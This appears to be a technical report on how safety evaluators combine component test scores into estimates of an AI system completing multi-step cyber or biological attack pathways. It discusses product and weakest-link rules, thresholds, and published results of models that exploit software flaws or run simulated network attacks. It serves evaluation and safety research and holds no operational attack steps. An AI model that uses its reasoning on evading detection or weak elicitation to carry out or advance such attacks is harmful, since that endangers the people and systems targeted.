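Differences between targets matter when the estimate covers a range of targets. For one particular target, the evaluator needs that target's own rates. If the attacker can recognize easy targets and attack only those, the average across all targets understates the chance of success. In the mixture above, such an attacker completes five steps with probability 0.59 instead of 0.31.

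Runs can differ even when the model and the target stay the same. An agent may happen to choose a good plan at the start, or misread the task and carry the misreading through every step. This links the outcomes of steps within a run. Separate component tests cannot capture that link, even on the same targets, because each test starts a new run. Measuring it requires runs that go through several steps.

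### What correlations between benchmarks show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which can look like strong evidence that steps are dependent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, explained 90% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance.

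These figures describe differences between models. Each model contributes one average score per benchmark, which doesn't show whether the attempts that pass one task would also pass another. For models A and B above, the first component would explain all of the variance, though neither model has dependent steps. Conversely, a group of equally skilled models would show no correlation between benchmarks even if every run passed all steps or failed all of them.

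Part of the general factor also reflects progress over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the first component's share fell to 77%. Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed 19 groups of reasoning tasks and found one factor that explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance and rose with model size. A second statistical model included size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score. It had two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. A version with the S-shaped relation but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominance of a single factor seems to depend mostly on how the analyst scales the scores, although Kearns attributes the second model's improvement over the first to separating size from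 ability.

Evaluators can use the correlations to set a starting estimate for steps that nobody has tested. If a model does well on most benchmarks, it will probably do well on a new task of a similar kind.

They also matter when the evaluator is uncertain about a model's skill. Suppose a new model is equally likely to pass each step with probability 0.9 or 0.5. The chance that one attempt completes five steps is then 0.31, as in the mixture of targets, and the product of the average rates is again too low. As with targets of unequal difficulty, putting this average into the retry formula overestimates the chance of success. For ten attempts, the formula gives 0.98, while the true chance of at least one success is 0.64. Reporting the two possible five-step rates, 0.59 and 0.031, is more informative than reporting their average.

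A general factor can miss a skill that one step requires. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an image version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which tests abstract reasoning by having the subject complete visual patterns. Scores were almost uncorrelated with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract reasoning (0.87). The study tested at most ten models, and only six for the ARC-AGI 2 correlation, so neither figure is precise. Kearns found correlations between pairs of tasks ranging from 0.93 (two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects) to 0.11 (a task about sports and one about working out who is lying).

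Krakauer reports clusters of skills beneath the general factor. With the first component removed, scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and scores on school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Krakauer takes the negative correlations between the two clusters as a sign of specialization, but they are weak evidence. When all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to sum to about zero, which pushes the average correlation toward −0.25 regardless of the models' skills. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations within the clusters are more informative, though they come from only 19 models.

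### Dependence measured in runs

Evidence about dependence within a single model's runs is scarcer. Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B through 512 episodes of ALFWorld, a simulated household. The episodes covered 134 games, most of them run several times, and lasted up to 50 steps. A step counted as a success if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between succeeding at a step and having made no mistake before it.

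The correlation was 0.079 across all games. Comparing only runs of the same game, which removes differences in difficulty between games, reduced it to 0.035. Shared difficulty therefore seems to account for much of the dependence, but some remains within games. The result also depends on what counts as success. When a step had to bring the agent closer to its goal to count as a success, the correlation within games rose to 0.395. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the lenient definition gave 0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the strict one gave 0.265.

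Even the weak dependence under the lenient definition had a visible effect. Multiplying the Qwen agent's step rates predicted that 49.0% of runs would reach step 20 without a mistake, but 62.2% did. By step 50, the prediction was 13.9% and the true share was 27.4%. These are shares of runs with no backward step, not of episodes the agent completed.

Part of this dependence comes from mistakes that spread from one step to the next, and it would not mislead an evaluator who tests each step from a clean start. Suppose an agent passes step one with probability 0.9, then passes step two with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.5 after a failure. The true chance of passing both steps is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In full runs, the average pass rate at step two is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 0.77, which is too low. A component test that starts step two from a successful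 step one measures 0.9, so the product is exactly right. Shared difficulty and shared skill, however, bias the product whether the rates come from full runs or from clean component tests.

Steps do not become dependent just because the same model performs them. Lin and colleagues also tested chains of four unrelated mathematics problems or trivia questions, answered either in one conversation or in separate ones. Errors were almost uncorrelated in three of the four conditions. The correlation was 0.089 for mathematics problems in one conversation, and Lin and colleagues treat even this as tentative.

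When copies of a model face the same question, however, they often make the same mistake. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for reading hints, and language models had to infer which one from a record of the opening rounds. When the record contained some evidence about a player, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. Three copies were all wrong 9% of the time, so they shared most of their mistakes; independent errors would have produced 0.15%. GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, was wrong 32% of the time, but three copies of it were all wrong only 16% of the time, about half as often as a single copy.

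Most of this agreement came from some players being harder to read than others. A statistical model that included only this difficulty and each model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Opus 5.5 showed additional agreement, with joint errors 1.66 times as frequent as the statistical model predicted.

The copies were all answering the same question, so the result applies most directly to retries and to steps that rest on the same judgment. A plan that needed all three copies of Opus 5.5 to be right would have a 69% chance of success if their errors were independent. The reported error rates imply that the actual chance is between 83% and 89%. Beaumaster and Schrater found a difference in the same direction for people. Three people were all right more often than independence predicts, by about 2 percentage points in labeling images,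 11 to 14 in judging emotions and 5 to 9 in forecasting.

Shared errors help an attacker who has to pass a series of steps but hurt one who is relying on a backup. Suppose two judgments are each right 80% of the time. A plan that needs both to be right fails 36% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% if they are fully shared. A plan that needs only one to be right fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones.

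Stage failures also appear together when agents collaborate. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half the information needed for a task and judged four stages of their conversation: whether they kept to stated facts, asked each other for missing ones, combined what they knew and rechecked the answer. Most failed runs had problems in at least two stages. This is suggestive at best. Many runs would have two failures by chance if each stage failed often enough, and rechecking an answer is difficult when the agents haven't combined their information.

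### When the product is too high

Success at one step can also make later steps harder. An attempt that spends most of its time or money on passing step one has less left for step two. A defender with a limited budget may protect one step well and leave another weak. If half of targets have success rates of 0.9 at step one and 0.5 at step two, and the other half have the reverse, each step averages 0.7 and the product of the averages is 0.49, but the chance of passing both steps is 0.45.

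Detection can work in the same way, since every completed step may leave traces that defenders can find. Suppose the chance of detection is 1% at the first step and rises by one percentage point at each step, to 10% at the tenth. An attacker who never fails otherwise then has a 57% chance of finishing undetected. Component tests in an environment without defenders would give this attacker a success rate of 1 on every step, so the product would also be 1.

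Some conditions worsen during every attempt, even one that is going well, as the record of earlier work grows and small flaws that did not fail any step add up. This also makes the product of the component scores too high, though strictly the cause is that the tests start from unrealistically clean states, not negative covariance. For five steps with a tested success rate of 0.9 each, the product is 0.59, but if the real rate falls by 0.05 with each step, from 0.9 to 0.7, pathway success is 0.32.

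Dividing work between agents can similarly reduce success. Sun and colleagues used tasks that a single model could usually solve when it had all the information. When two copies of a model each had half of the information, the success rate of the weakest models fell by about half.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue that agents' success generally falls faster with task length than it would if steps succeeded independently. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, the model would be expected to solve 33.0% of the long tasks, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo solved 53.5% of the short tasks. If a medium task were equivalent to two independent short ones, it would be expected to solve 28.6% of the medium tasks, but it solved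 12.1%.

The rest of their results do not support a general rule. The same fourth-power calculation underestimates success on long tasks for eight of the ten models. Mistral 24B, for example, solved 62.6% of long tasks, against a prediction of 30%. Treating each long task as four short ones is also a rough approximation, and the long tasks have different content, so they may be harder for reasons other than length. For one model, the share of runs that ended before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but mistakes in earlier parts cannot explain a failure in the first part.

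Their experiment with notes gives somewhat better evidence that a growing record can hurt performance. Agents could save notes, which the system added to the prompt at every turn. On longer tasks, this lowered the partial-credit scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. Taking notes also used up steps, though, so the longer prompt may not be the only cause.

### Do correlated errors lower success?

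Khanal and colleagues explain the fast decline by positive correlation between errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. This contradicts the covariance identity, so their derivation is worth checking. They assume that each of *T* steps fails with probability ε and that the failures of any two steps have a covariance of ρε², where ρ is positive. From this they conclude that

P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−ε*T* − ρε²*T*(*T* − 1)/2)

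so that a larger correlation means a lower chance of success.

Two steps are enough to test the claimed upper bound. Let each step fail with probability 0.1 and let the covariance be 0.01, which means ρ = 1 in the paper's notation. Successes have the same covariance as failures, so the chance of passing both steps is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.82. The claimed upper bound is exp(−0.21) = 0.811, which is below the true probability, so the derivation fails.

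Khanal and colleagues correctly show that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but they draw the wrong conclusion from this about success. If the average number of failures stays the same and more runs have many failures, other runs must have fewer. In the two-step example, the failure rates of the two steps add up to 0.2, but this sum double-counts runs that fail both steps, so the share of runs with at least one failure is 0.2 minus the share that fail both. Correlation raises the share that fail both from 0.01 to 0.02, which lowers the share with at least one failure from 0.19 to 0.18.

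A confused agent may stay confused, but its later mistakes don't lower the success rate because its run has already failed. If success falls faster than the product predicts, worsening conditions and harder tasks are more likely causes. This matters because Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. If the error rate at each step stayed the same, reducing the correlation would spread the same mistakes over more runs, leaving fewer runs without any.

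## The weakest-link rule

Positive dependence between steps raises pathway success above the product of the step rates, toward the lowest of them. The weakest-link rule is the assumption that pathway success equals the lowest step rate, which gives 0.5 for the five-step example instead of the product's 0.151.

The weakest-link estimate is exact only if every attempt that passes the hardest step also passes all the others. This is true when steps are *nested*, meaning that any attempt that passes a harder step also passes every easier one, just as a high jumper who clears two meters could clear any lower bar. The steps were nested in the ten attempts whose failures coincided, because the five that passed step five had also passed every other step. If some attempts pass the hardest step but fail an easier one, the estimate is too high.

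Adding ten more steps to the example, each with a success rate of 0.9, leaves the weakest-link estimate at 0.5 but lowers the product to 0.053. The extra steps make no difference if the steps are nested, because every attempt that fails one of them also fails step five. If the steps are independent, each extra step removes a tenth of the remaining attempts.

The success rate of a real pathway usually lies between the weakest-link estimate and the product. For the earlier mixture of easy and hard targets, the weakest-link estimate is 0.7, which is too high by a factor of 2.3 for five steps, 4 for ten and 12 for twenty. The product is closer for five steps but much further off for twenty. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) reports a similar gap for a small model answering chains of questions about a text. The model got 81.2% of individual answers right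 but only 16.1% of whole conversations, which averaged 13.5 questions. If every question had the average success rate, the weakest-link estimate would be 81% and the product about 6%.

### From missile parts to attackers' skills

A *series system* is a machine that works only if all its components work. According to a textbook reposted on Technocrazed, engineers at first assumed that such a system would be as reliable as its weakest component. This was too optimistic, because stronger components sometimes failed when the weakest one survived. Høyland and Rausand (1994) recount in *A brief history of reliability* that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all failed despite efforts to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, brought in as a consultant, then derived the product rule for series systems.

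Overestimating the chance of success is dangerous when building a missile, but it errs on the side of caution in a safety evaluation, where success is the harmful outcome.

Security analysts use a form of the rule when they ask how skilled an attacker has to be. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) lists minimum skill separately from cost and probability. The costs of an attack's steps add up, but in *ATM* (2023) the skill an attack requires is the highest level that any of its steps requires, and an attacker with a choice of attacks needs only enough skill for the least demanding one.

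*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which an intruder must pass a turnstile and then a secured door, either by forging a badge for the door or by following an employee through it. Suppose the turnstile takes skill level 2, forging a badge 6 and following an employee 3. The intruder then needs at least level 3. If half of all intruders have that, half get in, which is also the success rate at the door, the harder step. The steps are nested, meaning anyone who can pass the door can also pass the turnstile, because the model puts all skills on one scale and leaves out luck. It therefore can't represent an intruder who is good with doors but bad with turnstiles.

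### When the upper limit fails

The rule is useful for a cautious safety decision because pathway success cannot exceed the lowest step rate. If the weakest-link estimate is acceptably low, the evaluator doesn't need to know how the steps are related. A high estimate is much less informative, since pathway success could still be zero.

The rule is also less sensitive than the product to errors that affect every step. If every rate is 10% too low, the minimum is only 10% too low, whereas the errors compound in the product. However, the estimate depends entirely on one score, which has to be valid for the conditions inside the pathway.

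Weak elicitation, meaning a test setup that doesn't bring out what the system can do, makes that score too low. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one command, but a real attacker could allow many more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of leveling off. A limit measured with one budget therefore does not apply to an attacker with a larger one.

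The limit can also fail if earlier work makes the hardest step easier, for example by supplying information that the component task left out. Suppose 60% of attempts pass the first four steps of the example, and information from those steps raises their success rate at step five to 0.95. Pathway success is then 0.57, above the limit of 0.5. Missile engineers usually worried that parts would perform worse in flight than in tests, which doesn't break the limit. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* argues that laboratory tests cannot reproduce the combination of stresses on a missile in flight, so engineers have to test whole missiles.

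The limit can also fail for repeated attempts, because it applies to only one. If the steps in the example are independent, five independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 0.56, which is above the single-attempt limit. An evaluator can get a valid limit for five attempts by using the chance of passing the hardest step at least once in five tries, but here that chance is 0.97, which is too high to be very informative.

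Finally, the attacker may be able to avoid the hardest step. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and note that attackers can complete two of them by several routes. If each of three independent routes works 20% of the time, an attacker who can try all three completes the stage with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49, so the 20% score for any one route doesn't cap the attacker's chance of success. Sometimes a step isn't necessary. On school mathematics problems, Mavi and colleagues found that their model got 65.6% of final answers right but only 47.6% of steps, partly because some errors in the steps didn't affect the answer.

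### The minimum of noisy scores

Even if the test conditions are right, the lowest score tends to come from a step that scored below its true rate by chance. Suppose all five steps have a true rate of 0.5 and the evaluator runs each one ten times. There is a 91% chance that at least one step scores 4 or less out of 10, and the lowest score averages 0.32. If the steps are nested, the system completes the pathway half the time, but the evaluator would report an upper limit of about a third on average.

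The bias grows with the number of steps and shrinks with the number of runs:

| True step rates | Runs per step | True minimum | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Five steps at 0.5 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Twenty steps at 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The bias is smaller in the last row because the other steps are easier and less likely to score lowest by chance. The product rule has no such bias if the tests are independent, because the product of the scores then equals, on average, the product of the true rates.

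*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) identifies a related bias in measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. When some groups are small, chance makes the differences look larger than they are. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't automatically solve the problem, because each resample adds more chance variation.

One remedy is to calculate an upper confidence limit for each step and use the lowest of these limits instead of the lowest score. The confidence level for each step has to be higher than usual, because with five independent tests, 95% limits are all correct only 77% of the time, while 99% limits are all correct 95% of the time. The 99% upper limit is 0.70 for a step with 3 successes in 10 runs and 0.56 for a step with 44 successes in 100 runs.

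Evaluators can also use one set of runs to find the step that looks hardest and a fresh set to get an unbiased estimate of its success rate. If another step is actually harder, the limit is looser but still valid, because any step's success rate is an upper limit on the whole pathway's.

An evaluator needs an upper limit to rule out a capability, while a lower limit can show that it exists. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards once the lower confidence limit on a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is above zero. They chose this threshold so that the decision wouldn't depend on a single lucky run. But the exact method they use to calculate the limit puts it above zero after even one success, so a single lucky run would still trigger the safeguards.

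Pooled estimates use the scores from all steps to adjust each one. A *hierarchical* model treats the step rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each score toward the average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) has a model of this kind for groups of related questions. Applied to steps, it implies that for a step with *Y* successes in *N* runs, the estimate is

(*Y* + *d*θ)/(*N* + *d*)

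Here θ is the average rate, and *d* acts like a number of extra runs that score this average. With θ = 0.5, a score of 3 out of 10 becomes 0.40 if *d* is 10 and 0.32 if *d* is 1. The model estimates *d* from the data, and *d* should be large when the scores differ no more than chance would explain. However, the paper's starting assumption is that *d* is around 1, so evaluators with ten runs per step would need to allow larger values to correct much of the bias. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to stabilize the estimate for a task with 200 questions when the other tasks have 10,000 and 20,000.

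Pooling works best when there are many tasks to pool. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five runs per task to predict success over as many as 60 tries. Compared with using the raw scores, pooling reduced the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points on a set of 3,600 science questions, but only from 12.9 to 4.8 points on sets of 30 mathematics problems. The sets also differed in other ways. A five-step pathway has even fewer tasks to pool, so the result would depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Pooling also raises the estimate for a step that is much harder than the rest, which is usually the safer mistake.

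### Bottlenecks in AI risk assessments

Risk assessments often apply the rule informally, treating one hard step as a limit on the danger however much AI helps with the others. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) states that technical execution is often the main barrier in the build phase of a biological attack.

Anterola and colleagues examine this argument for their six-stage pathway. AI systems already do very well on tests of the first stage, which mostly requires information. Three later stages depend more on materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so further progress on the first may hardly change pathway success. They call this reassurance "a monitored, time-limited assumption", because AI tools and laboratory automation are starting to help with the harder stages too. They also found no test specific to one of those three stages, so the reassurance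 rests partly on expert judgment about that stage.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to confirm a bottleneck. In this randomized trial, 153 participants with little laboratory experience had unlimited attempts at tasks modeling a biological workflow. On one task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet. But only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three-task core sequence that included that task, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

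If another task was the bottleneck, the weakest-link rule predicts no gain from AI help on this one. The product rule predicts a rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, if nothing else changed. The trial had only nine completions in total, too few to distinguish these predictions. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pooled the tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. Their estimate of the ratio for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which is still compatible with no effect.

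Analysts disagree about whether help with the easier steps matters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model for designing proteins, contrasts two views. The first view is that a tool contributes meaningfully to the risk only if it can affect the whole chain by itself. The second, which the paper attributes to Sandberg and Nelson (2020), is that making several steps easier is enough to raise the chance of success, because it effectively shortens the chain. In the running example, raising the first two step rates to 1 increases the product from 0.151 to 0.21 but leaves the weakest-link estimate at 0.5. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether attackers who can pass the hardest step would have passed the easier ones anyway.

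Many of the experts whom Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thought that no single barrier blocks every attempt, and that removing any one would not make success certain. Righetti adds that the effects of removing several barriers can multiply. In Righetti's model, AI that taught laboratory skills and helped with planning would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any new safeguards.

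The hardest step may also differ between attackers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers it unclear which step is the greatest bottleneck in developing biological weapons, and notes that a tool's risk may depend on the attacker's resources. Suppose half of attackers pass step one 90% of the time and step two 10% of the time, and the other half have the reverse rates. Each step's average pass rate is 50%, so the weakest-link estimate is also 50%, but no attacker can complete both steps more than 10% of the time. Evaluators get a tighter limit by taking the lowest pass rate for each type of attacker before averaging.

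Once the hardest step becomes easier than the next-hardest, the next-hardest sets the limit. In the running example, raising step five from 0.5 to 0.95 increases the weakest-link estimate only to 0.6, because step four now has the lowest rate. The product rises from 0.151 to 0.287. The change is much larger when one step is far harder than the rest. If one step has a rate of 0.01 and nine others have 0.9, raising the hard step to 0.9 multiplies both estimates by 90, from 0.01 to 0.9 for the weakest-link rule and from 0.004 to 0.35 for the product. Estimates that rely on a bottleneck should therefore include the second-lowest rate, which shows how far the limit would rise if AI solved the hardest step.

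Such changes can happen quickly. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in any of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, completed all 32 in six of ten attempts.

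## Requiring every step to pass a threshold

The all-must-pass rule gives a yes-or-no result, which a developer needs when deciding whether a model requires extra safeguards. A model passes only if it reaches the threshold on every step. If all steps have the same threshold, evaluators can simply compare it with the model's lowest success rate on any step, but they can also set higher thresholds for some steps than for others.

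A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far each score is from its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 on each of five steps, a system that scores 0.5 on all five passes, while one that scores 0.99 on four and 0.49 on the fifth fails. If the steps are independent, the first system completes the pathway 3% of the time and the second 47%.

### What a pass implies

A system that just meets a threshold of 0.8 on each of five steps has a pathway success of 0.33 if the steps are independent. Without independence, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.8. Pathway success is 0 if each step stops a different fifth of the attempts.

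A high enough threshold does guarantee some success. By the lower Fréchet bound, pathway success is at least *T* if the failure rates add up to no more than 1 − *T*. Dividing this allowance equally among *n* steps gives a threshold of

1 − (1 − *T*)/*n*

For a guaranteed pathway success of 0.5 over five steps, the threshold is 0.9. The guarantee holds however the steps are related, provided that each is as hard in the pathway as in its test. Evaluators willing to assume something about the dependence can set lower thresholds:

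| Steps | Target for pathway success | Threshold if steps are nested | Threshold if steps are independent | Threshold for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.871 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.631 | 0.820 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.891 | 0.955 |

A pathway can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, so if a step fails a threshold of 0.8, this shows only that pathway success is below 0.8. To show that pathway success is below 1%, an evaluator has to find a step with a success rate below 1%. The threshold for proving a system capable is therefore much higher than the one for proving it incapable, and a system that scores between them could be either.

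### Thresholds in practice

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to agree on thresholds before testing, because disputes about what counts as dangerous do more damage after the results are known. Evaluators can base the thresholds on a level of risk they consider unacceptable, or on what attackers can already do without the system.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how to turn scores into capability levels. For each capability, evaluators sort the tasks by difficulty and plot the success rate at each level of difficulty. The system's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a chosen rate, such as 10%. Separate threat modeling identifies combinations of capability levels that would be enough for a given kind of attack. The system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination, so once the requirements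 are fixed, component scores alone determine the result.

If the threshold is a 10% success rate on each step, a system that only just passes all five steps could complete the pathway in up to 10% of attempts, or in 1 of 100,000 if the steps are independent. Even the lower rate may be worrying, because an attacker who can retry each step and keep all progress would need about 50 step attempts on average.

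OpenAI publishes ratings of its models under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Two levels, High and Critical, trigger extra safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws.

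In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI based an all-must-pass requirement on past incidents of severe harm. Every incident had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI uses three tests associated with these skills: capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text; CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications; and a cyber range, which is a simulated network. It calls excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders who might interrupt an attack.

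GPT-5.2-Codex had the best result of any OpenAI model on the puzzles, but an internal advisory group and the company's leaders rated it below High because it wasn't consistent enough. They therefore gave a component score a lot of weight, although they also considered other information.

Three months later, GPT-5.4 Thinking met all of the warning levels that OpenAI calls canary thresholds, even though it failed 4 of the 15 scenarios on the simulated network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats that excelling on the three tests is not sufficient for a High rating. But the company treated the model as High because, given its component scores, it could no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company again treated all three models in its next family as High in cybersecurity.

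The first Critical rating rested on broader evidence. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for a model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence.

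Component scores would have been weak evidence for that conclusion. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the company retired the puzzles and CVE-Bench because scores had become too high to be informative. Experts therefore gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. In a browser version that lacked some standard protections, Astra found unknown flaws and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through an operating system's defenses within 12 hours.

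These end-to-end tests match the first condition most directly, though OpenAI doesn't attribute the rating to any single result. Irregular's tests were less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra would have failed under a rule that required it to pass every test, including those challenges. But one genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something, even if it fails elsewhere.

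In biology, OpenAI did not require a pass on every test. It uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting for the High level, and compares scores with the performance of experts. Astra refused many questions, so the company also calculated scores that count refusals as successes:

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
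| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two of the four before this adjustment and three after it. As a precaution, the company treated it as High, but a rule requiring it to pass all four would have put it below High. For the Critical level, Astra missed the thresholds on all four tests of biological design, so any rule for combining them would have given the same result. Component scores determined both biology ratings, but the thresholds for the Critical level are preliminary, and three of those four thresholds rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

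EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations behind the ratings separately from those included only for information.

### Capable systems that fail

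Requiring a system to pass every test raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a capable one. Suppose each of five tests wrongly fails a capable system 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, 41% of capable systems will fail at least one test (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten tests, 65% will.

Correlated errors reduce this figure because the same systems then fail several tests. In the normal model described earlier, a latent correlation of 0.5 between the tests lowers it from 41% to 29%. If the errors coincide completely, it is 10%. This comparison holds each test's error rate fixed. But a poor prompt or a small budget that affects every test makes errors both more correlated and more frequent, which can leave the evaluator worse off.

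Chance alone can produce large errors when a system is close to the threshold. Suppose evaluators want to identify systems with a true success rate of at least 0.8 on each of five steps, and they test each step separately:

| Runs per step | Successes needed at each step | Fails with true rates of 0.85 on every step | Passes with true rates of 0.75 on every step | Passes with 0.75 on one step and 1 on the rest |
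|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 61% | 1% | 41% |
| 20 | 14 | 10% | 30% | 79% |
| 100 | 80 | 29% | Below 0.1% | 15% |

The rule in the first row rejects most systems that are barely good enough and almost all that are slightly too weak. It is much less reliable at rejecting a system with just one weak step, because only one test has to give a false pass for that system to get through. Lowering the required score prevents most of the false rejections but lets many more weak systems through. More runs reduce both kinds of error.

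OpenAI counts a cyber-range scenario as passed if a model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. This rule avoids many false failures, but it makes results on hard scenarios unstable. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial passes 56% of the time, so two such models would get different results about half the time. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that its predecessor had passed and passed one that its predecessor had failed, but these differences may reflect luck as much as ability.

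A capable system can also fail a test designed around a different approach. Gekker and colleagues recommend overlapping tests for this reason, and because weak models sometimes pass for reasons that look random. If each of five steps has two tests with independent 10% rates of false failure, 65% of capable systems will fail when they must pass both tests at every step. If passing either test at each step is enough, only 5% will fail, but more weak systems will pass.

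### Systems that pass but cannot complete the pathway

A system can meet the threshold on every component test and still be unable to complete the pathway. For example, it can meet a threshold of 0.5 on two steps by succeeding at each on a different half of the targets.

How evaluators run the tests can hide this problem. They may search for the best prompt and tools for each step, and there may be no single setup that works for every step. They may also allow a different number of attempts at each step. In OpenAI's three tests, a puzzle counts as solved if the model succeeds once in 12 attempts, CVE-Bench measures the success rate of single attempts, and the cyber range allows 16 attempts. Passing all three therefore doesn't show that a model could do everything in one attempt.

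The component tests may also leave out the work of joining the steps: planning, choosing between options, keeping track of what has happened and recovering from mistakes. Irregular tested several OpenAI models on separate challenges of three kinds and on CyScenarioBench, a set of long scenarios that demand this kind of work. The average success rates from the three system cards are:

| Model | Finding and exploiting flaws | Simulated network attacks | Evading detection | CyScenarioBench |
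|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 80% | 79% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73% | 88% | 48% | 11% |
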